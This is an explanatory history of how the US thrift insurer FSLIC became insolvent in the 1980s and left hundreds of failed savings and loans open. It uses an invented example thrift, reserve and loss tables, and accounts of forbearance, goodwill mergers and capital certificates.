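# FSLIC's insolvency and the failed thrifts it could not afford to close

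## Thrifts, their insurer and how a failed one was closed

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) was the US government body that insured deposits at savings and loan associations, or thrifts, from 1934 to 1989. Thrifts took household savings and traditionally lent them out as home mortgages. If a thrift failed, FSLIC had to protect its depositors and dispose of its assets. For most of the 1980s, FSLIC lacked the money to do this for all the thrifts that had failed, so hundreds of them stayed open, and many lost more money.

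At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts owed more than their tangible assets were worth on their own books, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the separate federal insurer of commercial banks. They made up about one in eight thrifts and held $220 billion of assets, nearly a third of the industry's total. Yet in 1983 only 51 thrifts failed, and regulators pressed another 34 into mergers. Most of the 415 kept taking deposits and making loans, even though their supervisor had their accounts. The eventual clean-up cost about $160 billion.

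### How a thrift made money, and lost it

An invented thrift with round numbers shows how the business worked. Its balance sheet in 1978, in millions of dollars, looks like this:

| Assets | $m | Debts and net worth | $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages at a fixed 8 percent | 100 | Deposits | 100 |
| Cash and buildings | 3 | Net worth | 5 |
| Goodwill | 2 | | |
| Total | 105 | Total | 105 |

Net worth is the thrift's assets minus its debts, which is what remains for the owners. Goodwill here is an accounting entry from the thrift's takeover of a weaker neighbour. The neighbour's debts exceeded the value of its loans, and the thrift recorded the difference as an asset.

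The mortgages bring in $8 million a year. If depositors accept 6.5 percent, the thrift pays them $6.5 million, which leaves $1.5 million. Staff and branches cost $1 million, and the remaining $500,000 is profit. A gap of about 1.5 percentage points between loan and deposit rates was typical, according to *The FSLIC Insurance Fund* (1983), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

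Thrifts were vulnerable because they lent at rates fixed for the life of the loan, while many depositors could withdraw their money within weeks. Federal ceilings on deposit rates had hidden this danger for years, but from 1972 money market funds offered savers a close substitute that paid more. In 1978 regulators began to let thrifts compete by offering a six-month certificate at market rates. Passbook accounts and traditional time deposits made up 95 percent of thrift deposits in June 1978. By December 1982 they made up 25 percent, on GAO's figures, and most of the other deposits paid rates that followed the market.

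In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, turned to controlling the growth of money to bring down inflation, and interest rates climbed. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981 (DeGennaro and Thomson 1992, *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*). Thrifts' average cost of funds rose from 7 percent in 1978 to more than 11 percent in 1982 (Brumbaugh and Carron 1987, *Thrift Industry Crisis*).

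At 11 percent, the invented thrift owes its depositors $11 million in interest a year but still collects only $8 million from its borrowers. With $1 million of running costs, it loses $4 million, and its net worth falls from $5 million to $1 million. It can still make every payment. Suppose depositors withdraw $7 million of their interest and leave the other $4 million in their accounts. Including running costs, the thrift pays out $8 million in cash, the same amount it takes in, and its deposits rise to $104 million. Similarly, GAO found that the real industry had an operating loss of about $5 billion in 1981 but a positive net cash flow of about $73 billion. A thrift could therefore be insolvent for years without running out of cash, and only a regulator's decision would close it.

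This thrift is worse off than the average one, which had some newer loans at higher rates. But even the average thrift paid 11.38 percent for its money in 1982 and earned only 10.80 percent. About 80 percent of thrifts had lost money in 1981.

The yearly loss also understates the harm, because an old mortgage is worth less when new ones pay more. A loan that pays $8 a year for ten years and then returns $100 is worth about $82 today to an investor who can earn 11 percent elsewhere. The FDIC's history uses a round figure, marking a $100,000 loan at 8 percent down to $80,000. On that basis, the invented thrift's $100 million of mortgages would sell for $80 million, even though every borrower is paying on time. The thrift also has $3 million of cash and buildings, but nobody will buy its goodwill, so it has $83 million to set against $104 million of deposits, a shortfall of $21 million.

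Some of that loss could still disappear if interest rates fell, because the mortgages would regain their value. If rates stayed high, keeping the loans would only spread the loss out. The thrift would take it as a shortfall of interest every year instead of all at once in a sale.

### The insurer and the supervisor

Without insurance, depositors at such a thrift would have good reason to run, because the first to withdraw get all their money and the last do not. Such runs can bring down sound institutions too. FSLIC's guarantee, which from 1980 covered up to $100,000 an account, removed the reason to run, but it also removed most of the private discipline on thrifts. Brumbaugh and Carron note that insured deposits made up 96 percent of the industry's liabilities, so the people who had lent thrifts nearly all their money had no direct incentive to monitor how it was used.

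Thrifts paid for the guarantee with a yearly premium of one-twelfth of 1 percent of their deposits. The rate had started in 1934 at three times that, or 25 cents per $100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums*. A thrift with risky assets paid the same rate as a cautious one. On $100 million of deposits the premium came to about $83,000 a year, so the invented thrift would have to pay it for about 250 years to cover its own $21 million shortfall.

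Insurance is meant to spread the cost of a few failures over many members, and for decades FSLIC did this. In the 45 years before 1980, only 143 thrifts failed. They cost FSLIC $306 million, less than the $427 million it collected in premiums in 1982 alone. The arrangement depended on failures being rare and mostly unconnected, but the rise in interest rates hit nearly every thrift at the same time.

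The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, or Bank Board, governed FSLIC and had three members appointed by the President. It also wrote the rules for thrifts, supervised them and chartered the federal ones. For commercial banks, Congress had made the insurer, the FDIC, an independent agency and left chartering to other bodies. The Bank Board had also long promoted the thrift industry's growth to make home loans easier to get. So when a thrift's net worth ran out, the same three people decided whether it had failed, controlled the fund that would pay for the failure, and were responsible for how the thrift had been supervised.

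### What closing a thrift involved

A closure began when federal or state regulators declared a thrift insolvent, usually after its book net worth had reached zero. FSLIC could then pay the depositors itself and take ownership of the thrift's assets. For the invented thrift, FSLIC pays out $104 million almost immediately and receives mortgages, cash and buildings worth $83 million. It sells these over the following months or years, and its net loss is $21 million.

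More often, FSLIC looked for a buyer. By 1983 it had closed a thrift and paid off the depositors directly only 17 times in nearly half a century. In a sale, a healthy thrift took over the deposits and some of the assets, and FSLIC paid it the difference in cash. Suppose the buyer takes all $104 million of deposits but only $50 million of the mortgages. FSLIC pays the buyer $54 million, keeps the remaining assets, and later sells them for $33 million. The final loss is again $21 million, or somewhat less if the buyer pays for the branches and customers, but FSLIC needs only about half as much cash at the start.

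The real cases followed this pattern. In the first half of 1981 FSLIC dealt with nine thrifts that had $1.6 billion of assets between them. It needed about $930 million in cash at the time, of which $560 million went on buying assets. Once it had sold what it acquired, GAO expected the cost to come down to about $350 million. The nine thrifts thus called for cash equal to 58 percent of their assets and a final loss of about 22 percent. (The invented thrift's loss is 20 percent of its assets.)

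An insurer can run short of cash to pay depositors or of reserves, the money it holds on its own books to meet losses, and the remedies differ. For example, an insurer with $50 million of reserves can bear a $21 million loss but cannot pay $104 million to depositors. A loan of $54 million solves the problem, because selling the failed thrift's assets will repay the loan and leave the insurer with $29 million. An insurer with $10 million of reserves and unlimited access to loans can pay every depositor immediately, but after selling the assets it owes $11 million more than it has. Somebody has to give it money, because further borrowing will not help. GAO tested FSLIC for both shortages by checking whether each year's cash income would cover that year's payments and whether reserves exceeded the present value of what the fund had promised to pay in future.

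"Resolution" means ending a failed thrift's separate existence by paying off its depositors, transferring its deposits or merging it with another thrift. From mid-1981, FSLIC relied mostly on mergers and promissory notes, which needed far less cash at the outset.

### Four measures of insolvency

A thrift is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. Whether it meets that definition depends on which assets are counted and how they are valued, and four measures were in use. By the end of its bad year, the invented thrift is solvent by two of them and insolvent by the other two.

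Under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that most US companies follow, a thrift records a mortgage at roughly the amount the borrower still owes and counts goodwill as an asset. The thrift therefore reports $105 million of assets against $104 million of deposits, and is solvent by $1 million. Tangible capital excludes goodwill and other intangible assets. Without its $2 million of goodwill, the thrift is insolvent by $1 million. Valuing the assets at what they would sell for today, instead of at their book figures, gives the shortfall of $21 million.

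Regulatory accounting, the Bank Board's own version, was the most generous. It let a thrift count toward its net worth items that GAAP left out, such as a rise in the value of its offices or certificates it issued to FSLIC in exchange for a promissory note. If the example thrift has issued $3 million of these certificates, its regulatory net worth is $4 million.

| Measure | Invented thrift, net worth in $m | All thrifts in 1982, net worth as percent of assets |
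|---|---|---|
| Regulatory accounting | 4 | 3.69 |
| GAAP | 1 | 2.95 |
| Tangible capital | −1 | 0.54 |
| Market value | −21 | −12.03 |

The industry figures come from Brumbaugh and Carron. The number of failed thrifts also varied widely, depending on the accounting measure. Brumbaugh and Carron count 80 thrifts as insolvent at the end of 1982 under regulatory accounting and 201 under GAAP, while GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) gives 222 under GAAP. The FDIC counted 415 by tangible capital. Two years later, 71 were insolvent under regulatory accounting and 695 by tangible capital.

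Nobody has an exact count by market value because, as Benston, Carhill and Olasov point out, thrifts did not record gains and losses on loans they had not sold. They cite Andrew Carron's estimate that the industry was worth minus $17.5 billion at the end of 1980 and minus $44.1 billion six months later. Many bankers thought market value unsuited to a business that meant to keep its loans. *Future of the Thrift Industry* reports that it looked to them like a liquidation value. GAO also pointed out that prices would drop if many thrifts tried to sell their mortgages at once. These are fair objections to using market value to forecast whether a thrift would survive, but it is still much the best of the four measures for estimating what the insurer would lose by closing the thrift now. FSLIC would lose $21 million on the invented thrift, and none of the other three measures indicates a loss of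 that size.

The Bank Board, however, acted on regulatory accounting. According to Brumbaugh and Carron, it generally put a thrift under closer control when regulatory net worth fell below a set share of liabilities, typically 3 percent, and did not close it until net worth reached zero. The invented thrift, at 3.8 percent, would not qualify for special attention. After about another year of similar losses, its regulatory net worth would reach zero and its market-value shortfall would be near $25 million.

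Forbearance means not enforcing capital standards, so that an institution stays open although it fails the standard that should trigger action. It was not new in 1982. DeGennaro and Thomson found that 996 of the 4,038 insured thrifts already fell short of their capital standards in December 1979. GAO distinguishes two methods. A regulator can exempt a thrift from the standard, or add to the capital the thrift reports, as the $3 million of certificates does here. The second method is harder to see from outside because the thrift appears to comply.

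GAO also says that the Bank Board forbore either because it believed a thrift could recover or because it wanted to put off drawing on the insurance fund. The invented thrift would recover if the rate on deposits fell below about 6.7 percent, or if the thrift lasted long enough to replace its old mortgages with better-paying ones. The Bank Board could want to put off drawing on the fund even when nobody expected a thrift to recover.

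## How far the fund fell short, 1980 to 1989

FSLIC had reserves of $6.5 billion at the end of 1980, or 1.35 percent of the deposits it insured, according to GAO's *Financial Audit* (1988). When Congress abolished it in August 1989, it had a deficit of $87 billion, according to GAO's *Thrift Resolutions* (1990). The rest of the table comes from the FDIC's history, which counts a thrift as insolvent if its tangible capital is negative.

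| End of year | FSLIC's reserves, $bn | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6.5 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1981 | 6.2 | 112 | 28.5 |
| 1982 | 6.3 | 415 | 220.0 |
| 1983 | 6.4 | 515 | 284.6 |
| 1984 | 5.6 | 695 | 360.2 |
| 1985 | 4.6 | 705 | 358.3 |
| 1986 | −6.3 | 672 | 343.1 |
| 1987 | −13.7 | 672 | 353.8 |
| 1988 | −75.0 | 508 | 297.3 |
| 1989 | −87 (August) | 516 | 290.8 |

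At the end of 1980 the fund held about $16 for every dollar of assets in insolvent thrifts. Two years later it held 3 cents, and by the end of 1985 little more than 1 cent. The reserves hardly changed until 1984. They then fell by nearly $11 billion in 1986, even though the number of insolvent thrifts went down slightly that year. The fall came in 1986 more because the fund changed its accounting than because of anything that happened to thrifts that year.

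### Why the reserves stood still

Before 1985, FSLIC recorded a loss on a thrift only when the Bank Board approved assistance for it, as GAO's *Financial Audit* (1986) explains. FSLIC considered it impracticable to estimate what other troubled thrifts would cost, so it recorded no losses for them. At the end of 1982, 415 insolvent thrifts were open, and the fund's reported reserves left out losses on any that the Bank Board had not yet decided to help.

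Closing the invented thrift, for example, would cost FSLIC $21 million, but the thrift still has a regulatory net worth of $4 million, so the Bank Board does not declare it insolvent. The Bank Board approves no assistance, and FSLIC records no loss. FSLIC does record the thrift's premium, about $87,000 a year on $104 million of deposits, so the thrift appears in the fund's accounts as a small source of profit.

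Lenient accounting for thrifts also made FSLIC look healthier, because any rule that raised a thrift's reported net worth delayed the appearance of its losses on FSLIC's books. From September 1981, for example, a thrift that sold its old mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list as an asset any part it had not yet deducted.

The treatment of goodwill mattered even more, because goodwill could replace a payment from the fund. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over the hypothetical one. FSLIC could cover the shortfall by paying the buyer $21 million from its reserves. Or the buyer could accept no payment and record $21 million of goodwill on its own balance sheet, which the Bank Board would count as capital. FSLIC's reserves would then stay the same, although the shortfall would be just as large.

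In July 1982 the Bank Board made the second course more attractive by letting thrifts write off goodwill over as many as 40 years instead of ten. It arranged 184 supervisory mergers that year at no cost to FSLIC. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the industry's regulatory capital. The $14 billion increase was more than twice the fund's reserves, though not all of it was a cost that FSLIC avoided, because goodwill can also reflect the value of branches and customers.

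The certificates that weak thrifts gave FSLIC in exchange for promissory notes also made FSLIC's own books look stronger. It recorded each certificate as an asset, which offset the note it owed. But most of these certificates (the type known as income capital certificates) paid out only if the thrift returned to profit and rebuilt its net worth to a set level. At the end of 1985, FSLIC held $2.3 billion of these certificates and expected to lose about a third of that. Two years later, it expected to lose 60 percent of the $1.6 billion it still held.

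### When the fund became insolvent

FSLIC's insolvency has three defensible dates, spanning more than six years. The date depends on which losses count against the fund: bills already due, the expected cost of thrifts that FSLIC had accepted as its responsibility, or every loss hidden in the thrifts it insured.

FSLIC could not spend all of its reserves. Garcia (1988), in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One*, divides them into a primary reserve, which came from premiums and investment income, and a secondary reserve, which came from premiums paid in advance. Congress began requiring these prepayments in the early 1960s, when reserves were falling. Thrifts still listed them as their own assets, so FSLIC could not readily use them. In 1980 the secondary reserve was only $0.8 billion of the $6.5 billion total. The primary reserve was $5.7 billion in 1982 and $3.8 billion in 1985. In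 January 1987 the Bank Board's chairman put it at $1.9 billion.

FSLIC could close fewer thrifts than even its primary reserve suggested, because closing a thrift takes far more cash at the start than it finally costs. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion of assets were insolvent even under regulatory accounting. Failures that year cost FSLIC about 15 percent of the failed thrifts' assets. At that rate the 71 would have cost $2.2 billion, which the reserves could cover. But for the nine thrifts it dealt with in early 1981, FSLIC had needed cash equal to 58 percent of their assets. At that rate it would have needed $8.6 billion at once for the 71, and it had $5.9 billion of investments. The FDIC concludes that FSLIC lacked the resources to close even these thrifts. Two years later, 225 thrifts with $68.1 billion of assets were insolvent under regulatory accounting.

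FSLIC never ran out of cash, however. At the end of 1987 it still had $3.4 billion in investments, mostly overnight Treasury securities. It could borrow $750 million from the Treasury and more from the Federal Home Loan Banks, the regional lenders that the Bank Board oversaw. It could also require thrifts to place up to 1 percent of their deposits with it, which GAO estimated would raise $8 billion to $9 billion. But the Bank Board said FSLIC could use that money only to meet a cash shortage, not to pay for closures.

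By the cash test, FSLIC was in trouble by 1984 but never became insolvent before it was abolished. This test is weak because FSLIC largely controlled when its bills fell due. It could keep paying them as long as it closed few thrifts, much as an insolvent thrift could keep going by adding interest to its depositors' accounts. The risk was a sudden demand that it could not put off. In January 1987, FSLIC's guarantee was the only backing for $2 billion of Federal Home Loan Bank loans to weak thrifts, slightly more than its whole primary reserve. GAO warned that the Banks might soon refuse to lend on such a guarantee, and that a thrift facing withdrawals might then be unable to pay its depositors.

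**Booked liabilities.** In its 1985 accounts, FSLIC for the first time recorded a contingent liability, of $1.56 billion, for thrifts that it had not yet agreed to help but probably would. The figure covered only near-term losses, and the Bank Board's own public estimates were already much higher. The Heritage Foundation's *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis* quotes March 1986 testimony by Edwin Gray, then the Bank Board's chairman, that 218 thrifts could easily cost more than $12 billion, and that even this might be too optimistic. If FSLIC had booked $12 billion instead of $1.56 billion, it would have reported a deficit of about $5.9 billion for 1985.

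FSLIC reported a deficit in its accounts for 1986, as its contingent liability rose to $10.5 billion and its reserves fell to minus $6.3 billion. The estimate had worsened quickly during GAO's audit. In January 1987 the chairman still put the primary reserve at a positive $1.9 billion, but in March GAO's preliminary results pointed to a deficit of more than $3 billion. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1987), published on May 27, gave an opinion on the accounts that was subject to FSLIC's obtaining enough money to keep operating and meet its obligations. The audit is the basis for the usual statement that FSLIC became insolvent in 1986 or 1987.

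FSLIC's reported insolvency depended on counting the contingent liability, which it had left out until 1985. Under the old rule, it would have reported reserves of $4.2 billion at the end of 1986 instead of a deficit, and $3.7 billion at the end of 1987, the latter figure including $1.2 billion of new capital. It would have continued to report that it was solvent, although its cash, promissory notes and failed thrifts would have been the same.

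FSLIC's losses in 1986 exceeded all its reserves, so it eliminated the secondary reserve, worth $824 million. According to Garcia, this reduced the thrift industry's net worth by the same amount, because thrifts had been counting the money as their own.

The new rule was much better, but it still left out many thrifts. It covered probable losses that FSLIC could estimate, which in practice meant mainly those at thrifts in its caseload. The caseload grew from 93 thrifts to 183 during 1986 and to 205 during 1987. At the end of 1987 the contingent liability was $17.4 billion, but almost 300 more thrifts, with assets of about $88 billion, were insolvent under GAAP.

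FSLIC thought these thrifts would cost it at least $5.3 billion, the amount by which their tangible net worth was below zero. GAO objected that past closures had cost nearly 70 percent more than that measure indicated, and that their cost had exceeded 20 percent of the thrifts' assets. It estimated that these thrifts would cost $9 billion to $19 billion. Adding that estimate to FSLIC's accounts would have raised its 1987 deficit from $13.7 billion to between $23 billion and $33 billion.

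Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, dates FSLIC's insolvency to the early 1980s. He defines the fund as insolvent once the unrealized losses of insolvent thrifts exceeded the market value of the fund's assets. He cites an estimate by the economist Edward Kane that the shortfall had reached $100 billion as early as 1982, and reports that Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, confirmed the figure in testimony to Congress in 1990.

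Kane's estimate appears to be about the right size when compared with other figures. Brumbaugh and Carron put the market value of the industry's net worth in 1982 at minus 12 percent of assets, or a shortfall of about $83 billion on assets of $686 billion. FSLIC's exposure was larger because it had to cover the shortfalls at some thrifts but could not offset them with the surpluses at others.

By this test, the fund may already have been insolvent at the end of 1980. Carron estimated the industry-wide shortfall at that date to be $17.5 billion, nearly three times FSLIC's reserves. Only 43 thrifts, all small, were then insolvent by tangible capital.

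The market-value test assumes that FSLIC has to cover every loss at current market prices, so the estimated shortfall can change quickly. When the three-month Treasury bill rate fell below 10 percent in August 1982, the losses shrank without FSLIC paying anything. A shortfall of $100 billion at the worst of 1982 could therefore have been much smaller a year later.

This objection is weaker for the later 1980s. By 1987 the Bank Board said most of the cases needing FSLIC's help resulted from bad loans and investments rather than low-rate mortgages. GAO noted that such thrifts were much less likely to recover, since a fall in interest rates does little to restore the value of a loan the borrower has stopped repaying.

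Market value is the best of the three tests for judging whether FSLIC could have honoured its guarantees in full, but nobody was obliged to act on it. According to Thomson, the government officially recognized the fund's troubles in 1987, when Congress first authorized new money for it, and recognized in August 1989 that they were beyond repair.

### The bill at the end of 1982

A federal commission estimated in 1993 that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. FSLIC had $6.3 billion, about a quarter of that amount.

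The commission assumed that the insolvent thrifts' liabilities exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent, rather than valuing each thrift. These thrifts held $220 billion at the end of 1982, and 10 percent of that is $22 billion, close to the commission's figure. The estimate is much lower than Kane's $100 billion partly because it covers only thrifts already insolvent by tangible capital, which held about a third of the industry's assets. Many other thrifts had positive tangible capital on their books but held mortgages worth far less than their book value.

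The 10 percent is a guess made a decade later, so it is worth asking how much depends on it. With $6.3 billion of reserves and $220 billion of assets in insolvent thrifts, FSLIC could have closed them all only if it lost less than 2.9 percent of their assets. It never did that well. The FDIC's figures for actual failures allow a comparison:

| Loss rate applied to $220bn of assets | Percent | Cost, $bn |
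|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1983, the cheapest year of 1980–88 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Failures in 1982 | 6.8 | 15 |
| The commission's assumption | 10 | 22 |
| Failures in 1984 | 15.9 | 35 |

FSLIC's reserves fall short on every line, but only narrowly on the first. The first line is best read as a lower limit, because the thrifts that regulators closed in 1983 were probably not typical of those they left open. Even without hindsight about the loss rate, the figures show that FSLIC could not afford to close all the insolvent thrifts.

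FSLIC might have been able to close some of the failed thrifts. At a 10 percent loss, its $6.3 billion in reserves would have covered thrifts with $63 billion of assets, more than a quarter of the total, provided it could raise the cash for the initial payments. That would have left no reserves to back the deposits of about 3,000 other thrifts.

### Premiums against losses in 1986

By 1986 FSLIC already could not afford to close the failed thrifts, and their losses were raising the cost faster than it could collect premiums.

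The industry held about $900 billion of deposits. On that sum, the regular premium of one-twelfth of 1 percent would raise $750 million a year, and the special premium of one-eighth of 1 percent that FSLIC also charged from 1985 would raise another $1.125 billion. The total is about $1.9 billion, close to the $1.83 billion that FSLIC's accounts show it collected in 1986. Investments and other sources brought its total income to $2.4 billion.

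In September 1986, 445 thrifts were insolvent under GAAP. They had $112.7 billion of assets and were losing over $5 billion a year, on GAO's figures. FSLIC did not have to pay these losses as they occurred, but each dollar a thrift lost added a dollar to what FSLIC would need when it finally closed the thrift. Garcia calculates that leaving the 445 open for one more year would add $5.6 billion to the cost.

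That figure multiplies a single quarter's losses of $1.4 billion by four, and the quarter may have been unusually bad, because the Bank Board was making thrifts write off more of their doubtful loans at the time. Operating losses, which leave out these write-offs, were $740 million in the quarter, or about $3 billion a year. The chairman of the Bank Board said that a different group, the 347 thrifts under the closest supervision, was losing $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. All three estimates are higher than the premiums. Only the chairman's is lower than FSLIC's total income, by $200 million before FSLIC paid its own expenses.

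FSLIC could not have stopped the thrifts' losses by using its premiums to close some of them. If each closure cost 25 percent of the thrift's assets, a rate Garcia uses as an illustration, closing all 445 thrifts would have cost roughly $28.2 billion.

At the start of the year, FSLIC spends a full year's premiums, $1.9 billion, to close thrifts with $7.6 billion of assets. Closing the rest would then cost $26.3 billion. The thrifts still open have $105 billion of assets and lose 5 percent of that, or $5.3 billion, during the year. By the end of the year, the remaining cost is about $31.5 billion, which is $3.3 billion more than before FSLIC spent its premiums.

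On the same assumptions, FSLIC would have needed to spend $4.7 billion a year to stop the backlog from growing, two and a half times what it collected. If only operating losses count, it would have needed about $2.7 billion a year, still well above its premiums. Either sum would have been enough only if no more thrifts failed and FSLIC spent nothing on its running costs or the interest it owed.

FSLIC could no longer make up its shortfall from its own income, and it could not easily charge thrifts more. The law capped the special premium at one-eighth of 1 percent, which FSLIC was already charging. With the regular and special premiums combined, thrifts paid 20.8 cents per $100 of deposits, while commercial banks paid the FDIC 8.5 cents. Garcia reports that the strongest thrifts were beginning to obtain bank charters and move to the FDIC's insurance. A higher rate could have led more of them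 to leave, and FSLIC would then have had a smaller and weaker group of thrifts to charge.

### From a $6 billion deficit to $87 billion

New money did not close the gap either. After Congress authorized $10.8 billion of borrowing in 1987, FSLIC expected to have about $28 billion to spend over the next ten years, more than the $17.4 billion it had booked for its caseload. But by May 1988, GAO thought that the roughly 500 thrifts known to be in trouble could cost $36 billion or more, the Los Angeles Times reported in *S&L Insurer May Need U.S. Bailout, GAO Says*. FSLIC's own estimate was $22 billion, and its forecast assumed that virtually no other thrift would fail for ten years.

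The thrifts FSLIC closed or sold in 1988 cost much more than it had projected. Frederick Wolf, GAO's head of accounting, told Congress in *Failed Financial Institutions* (1989) that FSLIC had acted on 222 thrifts that year at a cost of more than $37 billion, compared with about $15 billion in its earlier projections. About 350 insolvent thrifts were still open, and GAO expected them to cost roughly another $40 billion.

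These figures largely explain the fall in reserves to minus $75 billion at the end of 1988. The two groups of thrifts would cost $77 billion, and FSLIC had set aside only $17.4 billion. Adding the remaining $60 billion to the previous year's deficit of $13.7 billion gives about $73 billion. Much of this came from thrifts that had been insolvent for years but whose cost FSLIC had only now recorded.

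GAO's *Financial Audit* (1989), which covers the accounts for 1988, came out on October 31, 1989, nearly three months after Congress abolished the fund. By then the deficit had reached $87 billion, made up of what FSLIC had promised to the buyers of failed thrifts and what it expected to pay for the insolvent ones still open. At the 1986 rate, paying it off would have taken about 46 years of premiums.

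## The view that lack of money forced the insurer to wait

By 1987 the usual explanation for FSLIC's inaction was lack of money. Garcia, who ran an economic analysis group at GAO, wrote that forbearance was "being forced on a reluctant Bank Board" for lack of money. In its May 1987 review of the policy, GAO attributed the continued use of forbearance to FSLIC's lack of funds. The Los Angeles Times' *Outlook Grim for Recovery of 445 Ailing S&Ls* reported GAO's view that the depleted fund had made forbearance unavoidable. Looking back from the 1990s, the FDIC called the lack of real resources for closing thrifts the primary problem.

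The argument has four premises:

1. Closing a failed thrift takes money.
2. FSLIC had much less money than the failed thrifts would cost.
3. It could not raise the difference by itself.
4. Nothing cheaper would have stopped the losses.

If all four are true, FSLIC could only leave the thrifts open. The fund's accounts support the first two, at least when applied to closing all the failed thrifts at once. The best evidence that FSLIC could not raise the money comes from *Testimony of Richard T. Pratt* (1988), which Pratt gave to the Senate Banking Committee five years after he left as chairman of the Bank Board.

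FSLIC's regular income came from thrifts, and Pratt argued that the healthy ones could not cover its shortfall, which he put at $50 billion to $75 billion. Their combined tangible net worth was only $35 billion. Insolvent thrifts were losing about $6 billion a year on their operations. Solvent thrifts would have had to pay a premium of 72 cents per $100 of deposits just to cover those losses, when they were already paying 20.8 cents. That premium would have taken most or all of their profits, which by Pratt's figures were about $5 billion in 1987, without paying for any insolvent thrifts to be closed.

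A one-off levy would have had a similar effect. According to Garcia's figures, 598 thrifts had GAAP net worth between zero and 3 percent of their assets in September 1986. A levy of 1 percent of deposits would have equaled about 0.8 percent of a typical thrift's assets. If thrifts had been required to write it off, even the strongest of the 598 would have lost more than a quarter of its capital.

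The situation had been worse in 1982, when, by Pratt's account, virtually every thrift had a negative net worth at market prices. FSLIC could hardly have charged sound thrifts for the failures of the others, because almost none were sound by that measure.

Insolvent thrifts were also unlikely to earn their way back. A thrift with fewer assets than debts must earn a higher rate than it pays merely to break even. Garcia writes the condition for a profit as

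r / c > L / A

where r is the return on assets, c is the rate paid on liabilities, L is liabilities and A is assets. In early 1988 the average insolvent thrift had 76 cents of interest-earning assets for each dollar it owed, according to Pratt. At 8 percent it owed 8 cents of interest a year on that dollar, so the 76 cents had to earn 10.5 percent before the thrift paid any staff. The usual gap between loan and deposit rates was about 1.5 percentage points, and this thrift needed 2.5 just to pay its interest. It could hope to earn that only by taking large risks.

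All this evidence dates from 1987 and 1988, and it fits the later years of the decade much better than the earlier ones. Garcia says that Congress and the Bank Board found delay acceptable in 1982 because they expected interest rates to fall. In his testimony, Pratt, who ran the Bank Board at the time, lists "buying time" as one of his board's five aims, so that the economy could improve and thrifts could rearrange their balance sheets. He does not attribute the delay to a lack of money in the insurance fund.

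### Mergers that cost the fund nothing

The cheapest way to resolve a failed thrift was to have a healthy one absorb it without payment from FSLIC. The Bank Board could force an insolvent thrift to merge, and Garcia counts 166 mergers of this kind in 1982 (the FDIC's figure is 184), more than three-quarters of that year's 213 resolutions. By 1986 the number of these mergers had fallen to four.

Accounting rules explain much of the appeal in 1982. A buyer that took over the hypothetical thrift for nothing could write off the $21 million of goodwill over 40 years, or about $0.5 million a year. It recorded the mortgages at their market value of $80 million, but the borrowers still owed $100 million. The buyer could add the $20 million difference to its income as they repaid, usually over about ten years, or $2 million a year. Its reported profit therefore rose by about $1.5 million a year for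 ten years, although it had taken on a $21 million shortfall. Under the old ten-year limit for writing off goodwill, a charge of $2.1 million a year would have cancelled the gain.

This worked only if the borrowers repaid in full. Once bad loans replaced low-rate mortgages as the main cause of thrift failures, a buyer could no longer count on recovering the difference.

Garcia gives other reasons why buyers ran out. Taking over a failed thrift had been one of the few ways to enter another state, but by the mid-1980s banks and thrifts could cross state lines much more easily. Federal Reserve restrictions also discouraged bank holding companies from buying thrifts.

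The remaining reasons are financial. In earlier deals FSLIC had often relieved the buyer of the worst loans. Garcia cites a 1987 paper by Lawrence Connell, who argued that FSLIC could no longer afford to do this, and that few buyers wanted a thrift full of loans that would be hard to collect. FSLIC could promise to cover a buyer's losses instead, but its own insolvency made such promises doubtful.

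Without the free mergers, FSLIC could not keep up with the insolvencies. It paid for between 26 and 47 assisted mergers and liquidations a year from 1982 to 1986, while the number of thrifts insolvent under GAAP doubled from 222 to 445. In May 1988 GAO told Congress that FSLIC was wrong to assume it could still deal with its troubled thrifts through mergers.

Pratt's board had tried to widen the pool of buyers by marketing failed thrifts across state lines and inviting commercial banks and industrial companies to bid. Pratt testified that this cut the cost of a typical case from about 75 percent of the cost of liquidation to about 25 percent. For the invented thrift, the cost would fall from about $16 million to about $5 million. Some of the saving probably came from competition among bidders, but where a buyer accepted goodwill instead of cash, the loss moved to the buyer's balance sheet.

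The government later paid for some of this. In 1989 Congress gave thrifts five years to stop counting this goodwill as capital. According to the FDIC, that change and tighter capital rules quickly left a number of them insolvent or close to it. Many sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of three of them.

### Certificates and replacement managers

If FSLIC found no buyer for a thrift, it could keep the thrift above the Bank Board's closure line by exchanging promissory notes for the thrift's capital certificates. This took little or no cash, but it did not reduce the thrift's losses. The hypothetical thrift was losing $4 million a year, so another $3 million of certificates would have postponed its closure by nine months.

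Certificates could also raise FSLIC's final bill by making it pay people it had never insured. GAO explains that if the thrift failed anyway, FSLIC's note became one of the thrift's assets, and the proceeds went to all the thrift's unsecured creditors.

In April 1985 FSLIC began the Management Consignment Program for some of the worst cases. The managers and directors of a failing thrift resigned, and FSLIC brought in replacements, usually under contract from a healthier thrift. FSLIC intended the arrangement to last only until it could sell, merge or close the thrift. According to GAO, the program's advantages for FSLIC included delaying the use of the fund's cash and gaining time to find out what the thrift's assets were worth.

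The program became a place to keep thrifts that FSLIC could not afford to close. By the end of 1986 it had taken in 54, of which four had found buyers and three had closed. GAO examined the 45 still there:

| The 45 thrifts in the program | On entry | December 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets, $bn | 25.0 | 20.2 |
| Insolvent under GAAP | 38 | 45 |
| Combined GAAP net worth, $bn | −0.8 | −3.5 |
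| Yearly rate of loss, percent of assets | 9.8 | 19.8 |

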